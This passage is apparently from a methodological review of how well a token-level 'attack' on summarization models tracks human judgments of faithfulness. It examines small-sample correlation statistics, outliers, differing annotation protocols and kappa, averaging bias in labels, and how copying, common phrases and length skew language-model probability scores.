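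T5's count of half an out-of-article error on CNN/DM is also unusually low. Pagnoni and colleagues found that such errors made up 4 to 17 percent of the total for five systems on CNN/DM, compared with 34 to 45 percent for four systems on XSum. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, annotated summaries by BART and PEGASUS and found more out-of-article errors than misused details on both datasets. The T5 result probably exaggerates the difference between the datasets, but out-of-article errors were a bigger problem on XSum in all three studies.

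These errors make the near-perfect correlation on XSum puzzling. Cao and Wang found an out-of-article error in 58.7 percent of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0 percent of PEGASUS's. Annotators judged 66.7 and 60.7 percent of the two systems' summaries unfaithful, so nearly nine in ten of BART's unfaithful summaries and over seven in ten of PEGASUS's contain an error that no rival from the article could represent. The attack still ranks the two systems correctly, so it can't be relying only on detecting the errors that annotators found.

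One possible link is uncertainty. Cao and Wang found that BART and PEGASUS tended to give the first token of a name or number a lower probability when that name or number was an out-of-article error. In one summary, BART named Manchester City as the opponents in Wayne Rooney's testimonial match, which the article did not support, and gave the first token of "Manchester City" a probability of 0.10. A model that is often uncertain about which name comes next may both rank a wrong name above the correct one and invent names when it writes freely. Alternatively, better models may simply make fewer errors of every kind, in which case almost any measure of quality would give the same ranking.

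The difference between the datasets may also have shrunk since 2022. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrote unfaithful summaries for 17 percent of CNN/DM articles and 25 percent of XSum articles. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B had rates of 64 and 70 percent. Pooling the datasets would distort the result much less with gaps of six to eight points instead of 45.

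### How much five systems can show

Five systems are enough to make coincidence unlikely, but too few to measure precisely how strong the relation is. If the attack ranked five systems at random, it would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the annotators' order exactly, and a 5 in 120 chance of either matching it or swapping only one neighbouring pair.

The usual way to put a range around a correlation is the Fisher transformation, which converts *r* to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal. For *n* points, the 95 percent interval is

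tanh(arctanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)).

With *r* = 0.57 and *n* = 10, arctanh *r* is about 0.65 and the margin is 0.74. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.88, so the pooled data are compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one. The intervals for the separate datasets are 0.91 to 1.00 on XSum and 0.31 to 1.00 on CNN/DM.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The Fisher formula assumes ten independent points, but the same five systems appear twice, and a model with strong pre-training is likely to do well on both datasets. It also assumes normally distributed data. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested the formula by splitting the systems and articles in three datasets into random halves. They computed an interval from one half and checked whether it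 contained the correlation in the other, repeating this 1,000 times. An accurate method's intervals would contain it about 95 percent of the time, but the Fisher intervals did so in only 72 to 87 percent of trials. Resampling both systems and articles worked better, but it requires scores for individual summaries, and Wu and colleagues' table gives only averages.

Even with many systems, a metric's correlation with human judgments can be very uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues tested ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, on 16 systems and 100 CNN/DM articles. They used Kendall's coefficient, which compares the number of pairs that two measures rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders. Its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) shows that such intervals narrow when annotators judge more summaries. *LLM Persuasion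 Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing two benchmarks, and estimates that the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27 with fifteen models. By the same formula, it is 0.5 with five.

The attack's correlation with human judgments on CNN/DM depends partly on one outlier, the Transformer. Its human-judged error rate is 74.8 percent, while the other four systems lie between 13.3 and 27.2 percent. Without the Transformer, the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.68, and the interval for the remaining four systems runs from −0.81 to 0.99. On XSum, the correlation is 0.99 with or without the Transformer.

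Research on machine translation shows that outliers can make a metric appear to match human judgments better than it does. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined metrics for 22 English–German translation systems. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but this fell to −0.01 when two outliers were removed. Its scores separated the worst systems from the others but were useless for comparing the rest. Correlations in small samples were just as unstable. For German–English, the metric BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human ratings among the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 among the top four.

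Mathur and colleagues remove a system as an outlier if its human score is more than 2.5 units from the median, where one unit is the typical distance from the median. On CNN/DM, this rule would remove the Transformer, at about 16 units, and PEGASUS, at 4.5. The human error rates of the three remaining systems differ by at most 2.5 points. The rule would remove no systems on XSum.

The Transformer's error rate on CNN/DM also seems to belong to another system. Wu and colleagues took it from the annotations of Pagnoni and colleagues, who did not examine a Transformer trained from scratch on that dataset. The 74.8 percent in those annotations is for an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The most influential point on CNN/DM thus combines one system's attack rate with another's error rate, so 0.68 is a better guide than 0.94. BERTSum on XSum has a similar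 mismatch, because its 83.7 percent belongs to a different summarizer built on BERT, but the correlation stays at 0.99 when BERTSum is left out.

Matching human rankings is also easier when systems differ widely in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) notes that researchers usually evaluate metrics on such systems, then use the metrics to compare systems that are nearly equal. Recent papers reported an average improvement on CNN/DM of 0.5 points in ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. For pairs of systems closer than that, Deutsch and colleagues found almost no relation between ROUGE-1 and human rankings.

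Five pairs of systems tested on the same dataset have attack rates less than five points apart, and the attack ranks four of these pairs correctly. But in four of the five, the human-judged error rates differ by six points or less, which is too little to establish which system is better from samples of one or two hundred summaries. The only clear case is BART and PEGASUS on CNN/DM. No one seems to have repeated the comparison since with a larger set of systems, so whether the attack can separate similar models remains almost untested.

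### Faithfulness or general quality?

ROUGE-L tracks human judgments almost as well as the attack within each dataset, with correlations of −0.98 and −0.95, and better than the attack when the datasets are pooled, at −0.85. This is a problem for the claim that the attack measures faithfulness, because ROUGE-L doesn't use the article. It gives a high score to a summary that names the wrong captain but otherwise repeats the reference.

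Social scientists expect a measure to agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and to agree less with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, which is meant to reveal social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities.

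The attack has convergent validity, at least on XSum, but its discriminant validity is in doubt. Its correlation with ROUGE-L is −0.99 on XSum and −0.89 on CNN/DM, about as strong as its correlation with human-judged error. Part of this may come from the shared use of reference summaries. The attack tests whether a model prefers the reference's name at the reference's position, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's summary resembles the reference, so a model that has learned to imitate the references well should do better on both. Desai and colleagues found a comparable effect among benchmarks, where a shared scoring format predicted similar results more strongly than a shared concept did.

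ROUGE-L also shows that a metric can correlate highly with human judgments across systems but weakly on individual summaries. When Pagnoni and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of single summaries, controlling for the system, the correlation was 0.11 on CNN/DM and 0.16 on XSum, so it was almost useless for finding unfaithful summaries. Yet when scores are averaged over each system, ROUGE-L ranks the five XSum systems in the same order as human judgments. The attack could have the same weakness, and Wu and colleagues' results can't rule this out because they report no comparison for individual summaries.

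Some evidence suggests that the attack measures more than general quality. Without the Transformer, the attack's correlation with human error on CNN/DM is 0.68, and ROUGE-L's is −0.52. With each dataset's averages subtracted, the correlations across all ten points are 0.87 for the attack and −0.74 for ROUGE-L. More directly, after removing what ROUGE-L predicts from both the attack rates and the human error rates, the remainders correlate at 0.99 on XSum and 0.64 on CNN/DM, which suggests that the attack helps predict human error beyond what ROUGE-L predicts.

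But very little variation is left to correlate. On XSum, the remainders are less than two points for the attack and less than five for the human-judged error rate. T5 contributes most to the result, and its human-judged error rate comes from 100 summaries, so sampling alone gives it a margin of about 7.5 points either way. Another hundred summaries could completely change the partial correlation.

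BART and PEGASUS on CNN/DM offer a cleaner comparison because their ROUGE-L scores are identical, at 40.5. Annotators judged 24.7 percent of BART's summaries unfaithful, against 13.3 percent of PEGASUS's. The attack also favours PEGASUS, but only by 29.0 to 28.3. It ranks the two systems correctly where ROUGE-L does not separate them, but a gap of 0.7 points gives little indication that BART's summaries were unfaithful almost twice as often.

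A stronger test would include systems whose faithfulness doesn't match their sophistication. One candidate is the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, a 2017 system that can copy words from the article. Pagnoni and colleagues judged 26.5 percent of its CNN/DM summaries unfaithful, about the same as for BERTSum. They judged 62.6 percent unfaithful for Bottom-Up, a later system that adds a component for selecting content to the same design. If the attack success rate were also much higher for Bottom-Up, general progress in summarization would be a poor explanation for the agreement between attack results and human judgments.

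### Comparison with automatic faithfulness metrics

The attack compares well with at least one existing automatic metric for detecting unfaithful summaries. FactCC is a classifier that judges whether an article supports a given sentence, trained on CNN/DM text into which its developers had inserted artificial errors. Elsewhere in their paper, Wu and colleagues use FactCC and a newer metric, SummaC, as their two main measures of faithfulness. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the correlations between human judgments and all the metrics they tested as low, and give FactCC a Pearson coefficient of 0.36 on CNN/DM and 0.07 on XSum. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite them for the view that FactCC correlates well with human judgments on both datasets.

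On CNN/DM, FactCC scores the Transformer highest of the unmodified systems, at 83.3, ahead of BART at 80.7, BERTSum at 75.7 and T5 at 75.3. By the human error rates, the Transformer is the worst by far, with 74.8 percent of its summaries unfaithful, and the attack also ranks it last. This agreement may not support the attack, because the 74.8 percent figure seems to come from the LSTM. The Transformer's true error rate could be much lower, in which case FactCC's ranking might be right.

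XSum provides firmer evidence, because the Transformer's error rate there does come from a Transformer trained from scratch. FactCC again gives the Transformer the highest score, but its scores for all four systems lie between 23.6 and 24.2. The systems' error rates from human judgments range from 66.7 to 96.9 percent, a difference that the FactCC scores do not reflect. The attack rates range from 26.7 to 53.1 percent and rank the systems in the same order as the human judgments.

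The next table compares the three measures on the four systems for which Wu and colleagues give all the scores, which excludes PEGASUS. Higher FactCC and SummaC scores are supposed to mean greater faithfulness, so their correlations with human-judged error should be negative.

| Correlation with human error, four systems | XSum | CNN/DM | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate (should be positive) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
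| FactCC (should be negative) | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| SummaC (should be negative) | −0.93 | 0.54 | −0.78 |

Within each dataset, FactCC tends to give higher scores to the systems that annotators judge less faithful. When the datasets are pooled, it seems to work better than the attack because it scores CNN/DM summaries at about 79 and XSum summaries at about 24, and CNN/DM summaries are more faithful on average. Anyone who relied on the pooled coefficients would choose FactCC over the attack for ranking these systems and would get the ranking backwards. On XSum, SummaC orders the systems almost as the annotators do, so the attack outperforms FactCC there but not automatic metrics in general.

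However, the attack requires access to the model's probabilities and a human-written summary of every article. FactCC and SummaC require neither, so they can assess a finished summary even from a system whose probabilities are secret.

### Ranking systems is easier than estimating error

A measure can rank systems correctly without showing how many errors they make. On CNN/DM, attacks with rival spans succeed against PEGASUS 28.3 percent of the time, but annotators judged only 13.3 percent of its summaries unfaithful. On XSum, the attacks succeed less often, 22.4 percent of the time, but annotators judged 60.7 percent of its summaries unfaithful.

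The attack counts names and numbers, while the annotators counted summaries, which makes the CNN/DM result more surprising. Suppose a summary contains five names and numbers, each with an independent 28.3 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong would be 1 − 0.717⁵, or about 81 percent, six times the rate that annotators found. A successful attack must therefore lead to an error in the summary much less often than the term "attack success" suggests. The model may recover after favoring a wrong token at one point, or write a different sentence altogether. On XSum, the attack instead underestimates errors, because many of them involve information from outside the article.

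When a straight line is fitted to the five systems in each dataset, an attack rate of 30 percent corresponds to a human error rate of about 71 percent on XSum and about 19 percent on CNN/DM. Each additional point in the attack rate goes with 1.2 points of human error on XSum and 2.8 on CNN/DM, although the steeper slope depends largely on the doubtful figure for the Transformer. Neither line would be reliable for a third collection of articles, such as court rulings or medical notes. Someone would have to check a sample of summaries by hand before the attack rate could be used to estimate how often a system gets its facts wrong.

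## How reliable are the human judgments?

The human error rates come from three groups of annotators who worked under different rules. Wu and colleagues took the rates for the Transformer and BERTSum from Pagnoni and colleagues, and those for BART and PEGASUS from Cao and Wang. They used two annotators of their own for T5.

| | Transformer, BERTSum | BART, PEGASUS | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per dataset | 250 | 150 | 100 |
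| Annotators per summary | Three crowd workers | Two experienced annotators | Two professional annotators |
| What they marked | Each sentence as factual or not, then the type of error | The words that contain an error | The number of errors of each type |
| Rule for combining them | Majority vote | Discussion | Average |
| True facts from outside the article | Error | Not an error | Probably an error |
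| Kappa, XSum | 0.58 for both datasets | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Kappa, CNN/DM | 0.58 for both datasets | 0.45 | 0.70 |

### Three annotation protocols

Pagnoni and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw one highlighted sentence within the whole summary, decided whether it was factual, and chose an error type if it was not. A sentence counted as wrong if at least two of its three annotators judged it wrong, and a summary counted as unfaithful if it contained even one wrong sentence. To qualify, workers had to score at least 85 percent on a test. Pagnoni and colleagues also planted false sentences in the summaries and blocked anyone who judged fewer than half of them correctly.

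Their published rates don't seem to cover all 250 articles. With 250 summaries, each one accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so seven of the nine rates they report are impossible, including the 83.7 percent that Wu and colleagues use for BERTSum on XSum. All nine rates, and the overall rate of 60.0 percent, are possible with 147 articles from CNN/DM and 98 from XSum. If those are the actual counts, the 83.7 percent represents 82 of 98 summaries, with a sampling margin of about seven points either way.

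Cao and Wang hired two fluent English speakers with long experience of judging summaries. The annotators read each article with its BART and PEGASUS summaries and marked the exact words that misused information from the article or added to it. They looked up additions in Wikipedia, and discussed and settled their disagreements after every 50 samples. The rates Wu and colleagues derived from this work correspond to 100 of BART's 150 summaries and 91 of PEGASUS's on XSum, and to 37 and 20 on CNN/DM. These are presumably the summaries with at least one marked error.

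The T5 rates are harder to trace. Wu and colleagues refer to their own error counts but don't explain how they converted them into a share of unfaithful summaries. The average of two annotators' rates over 100 summaries must be a whole or half percentage, so the 26.7 percent reported for CNN/DM can't come from all 100. That figure would match 40 of 150 summaries, and the 82.0 percent for XSum would match 123 of 150.

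### What kappa measures

Two annotators who label most summaries unfaithful will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa also handles larger groups.

The kappas of 0.45 on XSum and 0.70 on CNN/DM may correspond to similar rates of disagreement, about 16 and 12 summaries in a hundred. Suppose two annotators each call 82 percent of XSum summaries unfaithful, which is T5's rate on that dataset. They would agree by chance on 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70 percent, so a kappa of 0.45 means that they agree on 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30, or about 84 percent. At T5's rate on CNN/DM, chance agreement is 61 percent, and a kappa of 0.70 means agreement on about 88 percent.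 These calculations assume that the kappas describe verdicts on whole summaries, which Wu and colleagues do not specify.

Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 over 4,942 sentences and say that 91 percent of annotators agreed with the majority. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of three people must agree on a yes-or-no question, which makes 67 percent the minimum. At 91 percent, all three agreed on about 73 percent of the sentences and split two to one on the rest.

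The majority vote was more reliable than individual workers. Pagnoni and colleagues compared it with an expert's judgment on 201 items and found a kappa of 0.86. But workers seem to have overlooked errors. When two workers chose the same type of error and the third disagreed, the third often saw no error. For pronouns that referred to nothing in the summary, this happened in about 70 percent of the disagreements.

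The three studies' kappas can't show which group was most careful. Annotators agree more easily on whether a sentence is factual than on which words are wrong, so Cao and Wang's lower figures may only reflect a harder task. Their annotators also resolved their disagreements afterwards, so the final labels should be better than a kappa of 0.35 suggests.

### Mixing protocols in one ranking

The rule for combining annotators' judgments can change the measured error rate considerably, even when the summaries are the same. Suppose 80 percent of a system's summaries contain one error, and each annotator independently notices 80 percent of the errors and never raises a false alarm. Averaging two annotators gives an error rate of 64 percent. A majority vote of three gives 72 percent, and a discussion between two annotators that accepts every error either one noticed gives 77 percent.

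How judges treat outside facts matters most on XSum, where systems often add them. Cao and Wang's instructions include an article about Khalil Dale, an aid worker abducted in Quetta, and a summary that says Islamist militants killed him in Pakistan. "Islamist militants" is an error because neither the article nor Wikipedia supports it. "Pakistan" counts as world knowledge because Wikipedia confirms that Quetta is there. Cao and Wang also accepted "Wayne" as world knowledge in BART's summary about Rooney's testimonial match. Pagnoni and colleagues make no exception for true additions.

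The more lenient rule therefore gave BART and PEGASUS an advantage on XSum over the Transformer and BERTSum. BART and PEGASUS also withstand the attack best, so the rule brings the human ranking closer to the attack's ranking. If 23 of the 50 BART summaries that passed contained a true addition, a strict rule would raise BART's error rate to 82.0 percent, the same as T5's. That is plausible, because *Hallucinated but Factual!* found that about half of the unsupported entities in BART's XSum summaries were true. Counting 23 more PEGASUS summaries as errors would raise its rate to 76.0 percent. With both changes, the correlation between attack rate and human error on XSum would fall from 0.99 to 0.92, so the difference in rules could explain the near-perfect fit but not the general trend.

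On CNN/DM, outside facts are rarer and the protocols seem to agree better. BART, the only system both earlier studies annotated there, has an error rate of 23.8 percent in Pagnoni and colleagues' data and 24.7 percent in Cao and Wang's.

Even so, the middle of the CNN/DM ranking is close to arbitrary, because BERTSum, T5 and BART are so close together and each figure comes from a different group of annotators. BERTSum's figure is also in some doubt, because the main text of Pagnoni and colleagues' paper gives 23 percent for BERTSum and 27 percent for BART, while the table in their appendix reverses them. Wu and colleagues used the table's figures.

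Five systems give ten pairs to compare on each dataset, but only two pairs share a protocol. In one of them, the Transformer and BERTSum, some of the error rates belong to other systems. BART and PEGASUS are therefore the only pair with both matching systems and a shared protocol, and the difference between them is clear only on CNN/DM.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule. They suspected that people who give a single verdict on a whole summary go by their overall impression and accept it if most of it is right.

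Most benchmarks have no human label for each sentence, so they used five language models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each judge scored every sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues then combined the scores of a summary's *m* sentences in two ways:

minimum = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ)

mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*.

A summary with two correct sentences and one wrong one scores 0 under the strict rule, which takes the minimum of the sentence scores, and 0.67 under the mean, which gives partial credit.

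Comparing how well the minimum and the mean correlate with the human labels tests whether the annotators applied the strict rule. If they did and the judges make no mistakes, the minimum is identical to the human label and the mean must correlate less well. If the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the annotators were probably not applying the strict rule.

This reasoning fails if the judges are too inaccurate, because errors distort the minimum more than the mean. A judge that wrongly flags 10 percent of correct sentences will flag at least one sentence in 57 percent of flawless eight-sentence summaries, giving those summaries a minimum of 0. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much error the test can tolerate. The limit was 17.5 percent of sentences on one benchmark, 32.2 percent on another, and 50 percent on the other two. They labelled 492 sentences by hand to estimate the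 judges' actual error rates, which ranged from 10 to 29 percent, each below the limit for its benchmark.

The four benchmarks cover different material. AggreFact-CNN collects CNN/DM summaries from earlier studies, while AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions. DiverSumm covers long sources such as government reports, scientific papers and meetings. HaluEval pairs CNN/DM reference summaries with false versions written by ChatGPT. The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall.

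| Benchmark | Summaries | Sentences per summary | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The small differences on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm do not prove that the labels are strict. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes accept a summary when at least half of its sentences are right. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60 percent of the labels followed this lenient rule. On DiverSumm, the two measures tied when 40 percent of the labels did.

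They also looked for actual mistakes in the labels. They called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but had at least one sentence that all five judges flagged. They then checked the unanimously flagged sentences in up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
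| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of these are the mistakes the attack is designed to find. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said they were six games from winning the title. Others are leftovers from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which an annotator might reasonably ignore.

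The manual check shows that labels of "faithful" can hide real errors. The evidence that annotators average is weaker, especially on the two benchmarks where it looks most consistent. HaluEval labels every reference summary as faithful by assumption, so its labels are not human judgments. The correlations there show that the references contain errors, but not how people judge summaries.

On AggreFact-Other, 54 percent of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues tried to label were unclear or fragments, because the software had split the text badly. They also tried the maximum, a deliberately absurd rule under which one good sentence makes a summary faithful. For two of the five judges, the maximum matched the human labels better than the mean did. Annotators probably did not work this way, so the judges' errors on fragments may explain much of the result.

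The accuracy check is also weaker than it appears. Zhang and colleagues write that the judges' error rates stay below the limits even when sampling error is included, but the intervals in their appendix cross the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. Their proof assumes that a judge is as likely to miss an error as to raise a false alarm, yet their prompt told the judges to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Extra false alarms would lower the minimum's correlation even if the annotators had been perfectly strict. The researchers also confirmed the errors themselves, and the check covered only 78 sentences.

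The study is fairly reassuring about the CNN/DM error rates. More than half of AggreFact-CNN comes from summaries annotated for Pagnoni and colleagues or for Cao and Wang. Those annotators marked sentences or words, and researchers applied the strict rule afterwards, so nobody had to judge a summary as a whole. Only 2 percent of the summaries labelled faithful in this benchmark were suspicious. The true share with hidden errors is probably higher, because a summary counted as suspicious only if all five judges objected, and they seem to miss subtle errors. When Zhang and colleagues read a small sample themselves, they found a mixture of right and wrong sentences in 28 percent of the summaries, while the judges found such a mixture in 14 percent of the whole benchmark.

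### One wrong number

Each XSum summary has only one sentence, so the minimum and mean of its sentence scores are always equal and the main analysis can't apply. But a sentence can contain several claims, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on claims, using about 10,000 sentences from two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had labelled each sentence. A language model split the sentences into about five claims each, and the same five judges checked every claim. The mean of the claim scores matched the human labels better than the minimum did in all ten combinations of judge and dataset.

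All five judges agreed that a claim was unsupported in 13.9 percent of the TofuEval sentences that people had called faithful, and in 9.8 percent of those from MSumBench. A manual check of ten of these flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed four errors in one and five in the other. This suggests that about one in twenty sentences labelled faithful contains a false claim, though twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. Annotators had accepted one sentence that referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386.

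The summary "Captain Joan Petrie has blamed a steering failure after her ferry ran aground outside Kelby harbour on Tuesday with 14 passengers aboard" is wrong only in the number of passengers, which should be 62. A strict annotator calls it unfaithful, but one who judges by overall impression may accept it. A test of names and numbers instead checks Petrie, Kelby, Tuesday and 62 separately. If the model ranks 14 above 62 but gets the other three right, the attack succeeds on one of the four spans.

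The attack success rate is therefore an average too. It counts a wrong number however good the rest of the sentence is, but one failure doesn't make the whole summary a failure. If annotators also give partial credit, the attack results could match their labels better than strictly correct ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic metrics in general can score well against human labels when both are averages.

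Missed errors would not necessarily change the ranking of the five systems. If annotators overlooked the same proportion of unfaithful summaries from every system, all the human error rates would shrink by the same factor, and their correlation with the attack results would not change. A more likely problem is that annotators miss a larger share of the unfaithful summaries from better systems. If an annotator notices each error independently with a probability of 0.7, they will catch 70 percent of summaries with one error but 97 percent of those with three. Weak systems more often make several errors in one summary, so human judgments probably exaggerate the gap between them and strong systems that get only a single figure wrong.

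Missed errors can't explain why the attack succeeds so often on CNN/DM, though. If every successful attack on PEGASUS reflected an error in its summary, annotators would have had to miss about five out of six unfaithful summaries, assuming each summary contains five names and numbers. The manual checks suggest they missed far fewer.

### Labelling spans in summaries by language models

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed their annotation around the two problems of outside facts and overlooked errors. They had ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, summarize 66 short passages. Eleven people, most of them experts in detecting unsupported content, annotated the summaries. Each summary had at least two readers, and most had a third.

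The annotators selected every doubtful span and gave it one of three labels. "Unwanted" spans contradict the passage or add something that is neither supported nor true. "Benign" spans go beyond the passage but agree with common knowledge or sound reasoning, and "questionable" spans are ones reasonable people might disagree about. Annotators also wrote their reasons, and the software highlighted sentences in the passage that resembled the selected words.

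The researchers then gave each summary the worst label of any span in it. From worst to mildest, the labels are "unwanted", "questionable" and "benign". One wrong number is therefore enough to fail a summary if an annotator selects it. Because benign additions have their own label, readers can decide afterwards whether to count them as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranks fourth of the ten models when only unwanted content counts, but ties for seventh when questionable and benign additions count too.

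Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.75 for separating clearly faithful summaries from clearly unwanted ones, 0.68 when benign cases joined the faithful group, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category. The researchers had chosen difficult passages, on which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries.

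The annotators reached this level of agreement only after discussing their differences, though they were free to keep their own views. When they first worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, and it rose sharply after the discussion. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss unsupported content. Wu and colleagues describe no such discussion between their two annotators for T5.

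## What besides faithfulness changes the probabilities?

Wu and colleagues treat a high probability for the right name as a sign that the model is following the article. But a language model also gives high probabilities to wording it can copy, to phrases that are common in any text, and to short texts. Any of these can determine whether a correct or an incorrect continuation gets the higher probability, regardless of the article's content.

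*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) measured these effects in an earlier generation of language models. In its Factual Inconsistency Benchmark, a model scores two summaries of the same news article, one faithful and one not. The benchmark measures how often the faithful summary scores higher.

The faithful summaries are reference summaries that the researchers checked and corrected where necessary. The unfaithful ones came from automatic summarizers. Seven abstractive systems gave 3,124 pairs for XSum, and 15 extractive systems gave 457 pairs for CNN/DM. The researchers tested 23 models with between 1 and 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The newest of these models date from 2022, so the scores are out of date, but the same calculation works for any model that computes token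 probabilities.

BLOOM, the largest model, scored the faithful summary higher in 72.4 percent of the XSum pairs, compared with 75.4 percent for the best model, GPT-J, and 50 percent expected from guessing. On CNN/DM, BLOOM did so in only 9.6 percent of pairs (9.2 in the paper's detailed results).

### Copied wording

BLOOM did so badly on CNN/DM because the unfaithful summaries there consist of sentences copied from the article. One article describes a passenger, Oliver Minatel, who woke on an Air Canada flight when a stranger tried to choke him. An extractive system picked the sentence about Minatel sleeping and then a later one saying that "the man" kept trying to leave his seat. "The man" is the attacker, but in the summary he seems to be Minatel.

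After the first few words of a copied sentence, a model with the article in its input can continue it word for word, so most of the later tokens have a probability close to 1. When a summary uses new words, several continuations are acceptable at each step, and the model divides the probability among them.

To check whether the errors affected the scores, Tam and colleagues also compared the references with copied summaries that were faithful. BLOOM scored the reference higher in only 10.8 percent of those pairs, almost the same as when the copied summaries were unfaithful.

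The attack takes all its incorrect names and numbers from the article, so a model's tendency to copy from the article raises their probabilities. This gives them no advantage over the correct name or number if the article contains it in the same form as the reference summary. Otherwise, copying favours only the incorrect ones.

### Common phrases and length

The simplest score for a summary is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. An extra token can never raise it, so short summaries have an advantage. Dividing by *T*, the number of tokens, corrects for this. The other problem is that some sentences are likely after almost any article. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for that by subtracting the log-likelihood of the summary *s* without the document *d*:

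PMI(*s*, *d*) = log *p*(*s* | *d*) − log *p*(*s*).

PMI is positive if the document makes the summary more likely and zero if it makes no difference. Tam and colleagues use PMI divided by *T* as their main score, including for the percentages above.

The figures in this example are invented. Only the first summary is faithful to the ferry item.

| Summary | Tokens | Log-likelihood with article | Log-likelihood without article | Log-likelihood per token | PMI | PMI per token |
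|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Joan Petrie blamed the steering. | 8 | −16 | −40 | −2.0 | 24 | 3.0 |
| A ferry sank. | 4 | −12 | −20 | −3.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Nobody was hurt. | 4 | −6 | −10 | −1.5 | 4 | 1.0 |

The faithful summary ranks last by plain log-likelihood. Dividing by length moves it ahead of "A ferry sank", which had ranked higher only because it was short. "Nobody was hurt" still ranks first because it is a stock phrase that is likely even without the article. PMI corrects for this and ranks the faithful summary first.

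The choice of score matters just as much with real summaries. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which BLOOM scored the verified reference summary higher than various alternatives.

| Alternative to the verified summary | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token | PMI | PMI per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, machine-written, unfaithful | 48.6 | 32.1 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| XSum, machine-written, faithful | 24.5 | 24.3 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
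| XSum, original reference before correction | 70.6 | 26.5 | 53.0 | 84.9 |
| XSum, artificial edits | 98.5 | 97.8 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| CNN/DM, copied, unfaithful | 16.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| CNN/DM, copied, faithful | 16.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 |

The second row is a control because both summaries are faithful. A score that reflected only faithfulness should be higher for the machine-written summary in about 50 percent of the pairs. PMI per token comes close, at 46.2 percent, but plain log-likelihood is higher for the machine-written summary in three-quarters of them.

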